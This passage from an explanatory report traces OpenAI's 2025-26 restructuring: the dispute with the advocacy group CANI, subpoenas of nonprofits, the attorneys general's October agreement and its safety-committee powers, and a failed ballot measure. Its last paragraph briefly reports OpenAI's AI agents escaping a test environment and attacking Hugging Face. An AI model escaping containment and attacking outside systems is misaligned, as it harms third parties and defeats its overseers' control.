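O'Leary's stated ground was that several of CANI's public positions echoed "themes and language" from Musk's efforts to stop the conversion. This is weak evidence, because almost anyone who opposed the conversion would have pointed to OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity. Still, OpenAI had reason to be wary of Musk, who was suing the company and had offered to buy the charity's assets. In counterclaims filed on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) called that offer a fake bid meant to disrupt its future. It was also reasonable to ask who was funding CANI, which was so new that no tax filing yet showed its donors but had already found a legislator to carry a bill that threatened billions of dollars of OpenAI's funding.

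CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk funded the group. She called it "grassroots" and said its funders included Lawrence Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting the bill, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024. The police concluded that Balaji's death was a suicide. His family disputes this and has asked Musk, who has questioned the finding, to investigate further. This request connects the family to Musk but does not suggest that he gave CANI money. POLITICO found no definite sign of a link between Musk and CANI beyond OpenAI's own suggestions.

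Warren was specific about Musk, but she did not give a full list of donors or say how much any of them had contributed, so outsiders could not check her answer.

### The subpoenas and the lobbying complaint

OpenAI next tried, by July, to subpoena CANI for information about its funding and any connections to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). At least seven nonprofits eventually disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI. The news report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists CANI, the San Francisco Foundation and the AI policy group Encode among them.

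The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, investigated the campaign. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as part of its litigation with Musk, according to a passage of the Standard's article quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #15*. The subpoena demanded documents about any role Musk had played in founding the group. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which drew on the Standard's reporting, OpenAI's leaders seemed to believe that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was also backing their critics.

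O'Leary defended the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that in October 2025 Encode publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

In July 2025, OpenAI also complained about CANI to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces California's lobbying and campaign disclosure rules. O'Leary alleged multiple violations of the Political Reform Act, which contains those rules. BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules*, a summary of POLITICO's reporting, mentions the allegations that CANI had failed to report payments for lobbying on AB 501 and that one of its responsible officers might be fictitious.

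The FPPC could check the first allegation fairly easily by comparing CANI's spending with its filings. The second would matter more if true, because a group that invents an officer gives people little reason to trust its account of its donors. Even if both allegations were true, they would not show that the hidden money was Musk's. Press accounts of the complaint do not report any finding by the commission.

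### The petitions of April 2025

By the time O'Leary's letter became public, opponents of the conversion had turned from the legislature to the attorneys general. In April 2025, more than 50 organizations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable funds were back under nonprofit control. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* valued those assets at up to $300 billion.

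On 23 April, more than 30 people, including Nobel laureates, legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, sent a 25-page letter to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. The signatories, who called themselves Not for Private Gain (2025), argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build AGI, so the attorneys general should ask whether the restructuring served that mission. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change* that Musk's case rested instead on a claim of breach of contract.

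Geoffrey Hinton, whom Warren had named as a supporter of CANI, told reporters he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk," according to NBC DFW. He was talking about the letter and may have known nothing about CANI's finances, but his remark shows that some people who shared CANI's position did not want Musk involved.

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had applied for relator status, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused in a decision it served on 14 April. OpenAI submitted that decision to the federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta continued his own investigation.

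### The revised plan and the October agreement

In early May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the charity's control. The for-profit arm would still become a Delaware public benefit corporation, but the charity would govern it. The Delaware Department of Justice says the change followed "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. The petitions and the March text may have added to the pressure, though there is no direct evidence that either caused the change.

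OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office on 15 May that powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it failed, had sponsored a "false narrative" about it. The company also pointed to its growing contact with nonprofits and a new commission of civic leaders. Jennings spent the following months reviewing the revised plan, with the investment bank Moelis & Company as her financial adviser.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. Most of the bargaining must have been over by then, because the memorandum of understanding between Bonta's office and OpenAI is dated 27 October, just two weeks later. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, and Jennings announced the same decision the next day.

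The memorandum, which the California Department of Justice published, gives the charity control through a class of shares called Class N. As long as the charity holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

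The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. A committee of the charity's board oversees the company's safety practices and can stop the release of an AI model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The company must also give the charity whatever research, technology and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the charity's board makes the final decision if the two disagree.

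Bonta's office gets regular meetings with both organizations. It must also receive 21 days' notice before the charity agrees to a change of control or mission, the loss of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review such a proposal at the charity's expense.

The case for this deal is that the charity kept control and gained a direct role in safety, while OpenAI got a structure that let it raise money. OpenAI also made an economic argument. The memorandum's opening clauses describe thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California, and mention the prospect of one of the world's largest nonprofits. Bonta seems to have given this some weight, since he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney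 General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Critics doubted that the charity would use its powers. Experts and advocates told CalMatters, in an article carried by LAist, that the charity was only nominally in control and that there were numerous ways the for-profit could end up making the decisions. Much of the concern was about the directors, because the memorandum required only one besides Kolter to serve solely on the charity's board and allowed a year to find that person. All the others could sit on both boards, which would mean supervising themselves.

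Not for Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the December 2024 plan had offered only a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. Compared with that plan, the agreement was a large improvement. The group said that it would watch whether OpenAI kept to the terms and that it expected the attorneys general to do the same.

The memorandum also lets the charity's board give up its Class N shares. Bonta's office would receive notice but could not veto the decision, and would still have to sue if it objected. The 21-day notice period is only one day longer than the one California law already required for a sale of substantially all of a charity's assets, although it covers more kinds of decisions.

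### What the March text would have done to the agreement

The October deal was much less exposed to the March text than the December 2024 plan, but it would not have been safe.

| Part of the deal, or later step | Likely result under the March text |
|---|---|
| The for-profit arm becomes a Delaware public benefit corporation | Allowed; the ban on conversion applied only to a charity's own form |
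| The charity exchanges its old interest for shares in the new company | Probably blocked as a transfer worth more than $100 million |
| The charity governs through Class N shares instead of its old managing entity | Uncertain; depends on whether it gave up any control |
| The charity licenses technology to the company | Uncertain; depends on what it still owned and its value |
| The company provides research and staff to the charity | Allowed; the charity is the recipient |
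| The charity later gives up its Class N shares | Probably blocked if it gives them up to a person or a for-profit |

The exchange of interests is the main problem, because the March text had no exception for an exchange that left the charity as well off or better off. OpenAI could have argued, as with the December plan, that changing a subsidiary's form transferred nothing. That argument is stronger for the October deal because the charity remained in charge, but a court could still have looked only at the economic interest that changed hands.

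Whether the charity gave up control is harder to decide. Before the deal, it wholly owned the entity that managed the business. Afterward, it chose the directors of a company, and those directors also had to consider shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. The March text covered even partial losses of control, so opponents could have argued that the charity had given up some control. OpenAI could have responded that the charity had the power to replace the whole board.

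The March text would have protected the charity's control better in later years, since the October agreement lets the charity's board give that control away. But it would also have barred the charity from selling more than $100 million of its ordinary shares to any one buyer within five years, even to pay for grants, though such sales have little to do with control. A public offering to many small buyers might have avoided the limit, but a bank that first bought the shares to resell them might have counted as a single buyer.

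The text would also have changed Bonta's negotiating position. He obtained the safety committee's powers, the free services and the notice rights in return for not objecting. If the exchange of shares had been illegal, he could not have agreed to that. Supporters of a ban could reply that OpenAI would then have stayed as it was, with the charity in full control and no need for concessions. Which outcome was better depends largely on whether OpenAI could have kept raising money under its old structure.

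The March text would probably not have applied to OpenAI's restructuring, because the attorneys general cleared the deal two months before the text, as written, could have taken effect.

### The ballot measure

CANI next turned from the legislature to a ballot measure. Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, filed the proposed measure with the state on 1 December 2025, and CANI sponsored the campaign for it. Ballotpedia (2025), an encyclopedia of American elections, covered it alongside two competing AI initiatives, one of them from OpenAI.

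The first version would have created a state board to oversee research charities with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission to benefit humanity or the public. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the board could have reversed conversions made since 1 January 2024. This would have put OpenAI's new structure at risk.

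Five weeks later, Ramarao (2026) replaced that version with the *California Charitable Assets Protection Act*, a 52-page text that no longer gave the board an express power to reverse past conversions. It would instead have regulated the companies and charities those conversions produced. Agreements with the attorney general, including memorandums of understanding, would have gained the force of law. A charity would have needed court approval to give up control of a company, and at least three-quarters of its directors would have had to be independent of that company. No more than one person could have served on both boards.

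The ballot measure took almost the opposite approach to the March text, which would have forbidden a few large transactions and otherwise left charities alone. The measure would have allowed conversions and then supervised the results indefinitely. A company developing "transformative technology" would have needed the board's approval before training a significantly more capable system, and could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for proceeding without it. The measure would therefore have regulated OpenAI's research as well as its corporate structure.

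The new text fixed several weaknesses in the March text. It explicitly classified control of a company as a charitable asset, let courts undo illegal transactions, and let any California resident sue. A successful plaintiff would have received 25 to 50 percent of the penalties. In some cases, including an unapproved loss of control, the company would have owed a fee at least equal to the market value of all its charitable assets.

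But the measure was also too broad, in a new way. It dropped the $1 billion threshold and covered charities engaged in research or "similar activities." It defined a conversion to include any structure in which a nonprofit kept control rights over a for-profit, even if those rights only allowed it to attend board meetings. A private university that took an observer's seat at a company founded by its professors could arguably have come under the new board's authority.

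*A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office's nonpartisan estimate of the measure's effects, said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of the measure's provisions. The office expected costs of millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly low hundreds of millions, mostly covered by fees and penalties.

Ramarao could begin collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and needed 546,651 by 3 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). To qualify for that November's ballot, she had to file them early enough for the state to verify them by 25 June. The petition failed because the total number of signatures filed was below the requirement, according to Hackeling's *Initiative* (2026), a 14 August notice to county election officials.

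The failure is weak evidence of what voters thought of the measure, since statewide petitions usually depend on expensive paid signature gathering. It is slightly better evidence that Musk was not secretly funding CANI, because he could easily have paid for a full signature drive, and a group with his backing would probably have managed one. He could still have helped CANI earlier, or decided that this measure was not worth the cost.

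### Calls to reopen the agreement

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. Shortly before it began, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On 6 May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta to revisit the October agreement. The trial did not undo the restructuring.

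One of the coalition's complaints concerned Cerebras, a chipmaker with a contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* values the contract at $20 billion and says that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. The coalition pointed Bonta to California's rules on self-dealing by charity directors (Hoodline, 2026). It is unclear how those rules apply to a contract made by a for-profit company under a Delaware charity, but the overlap between the two boards makes the concern more serious.

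OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public added some urgency. In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of the coalition, warned investors that a charity ultimately controls the company they would be investing in. Bonta is not known to have reopened the agreement.

OpenAI did meet one one-year deadline about seven weeks early, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the charity's board alone on 9 September. According to the coalition's report card, that left nine of the charity's eleven directors on both boards. The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, which seems fair, though Bonta had agreed to that minimum.

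The report card also criticized OpenAI for removing references to safety from its mission statement and closing several safety teams. Removing the references may not breach the agreement, which ties the mission to the charity's certificate of incorporation and not to other descriptions of the mission.

The agreement's safety terms faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The charity's safety committee was responsible for overseeing how the company both developed and released its models. Bonta's office announced that it was investigating the attack. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents only afterward.
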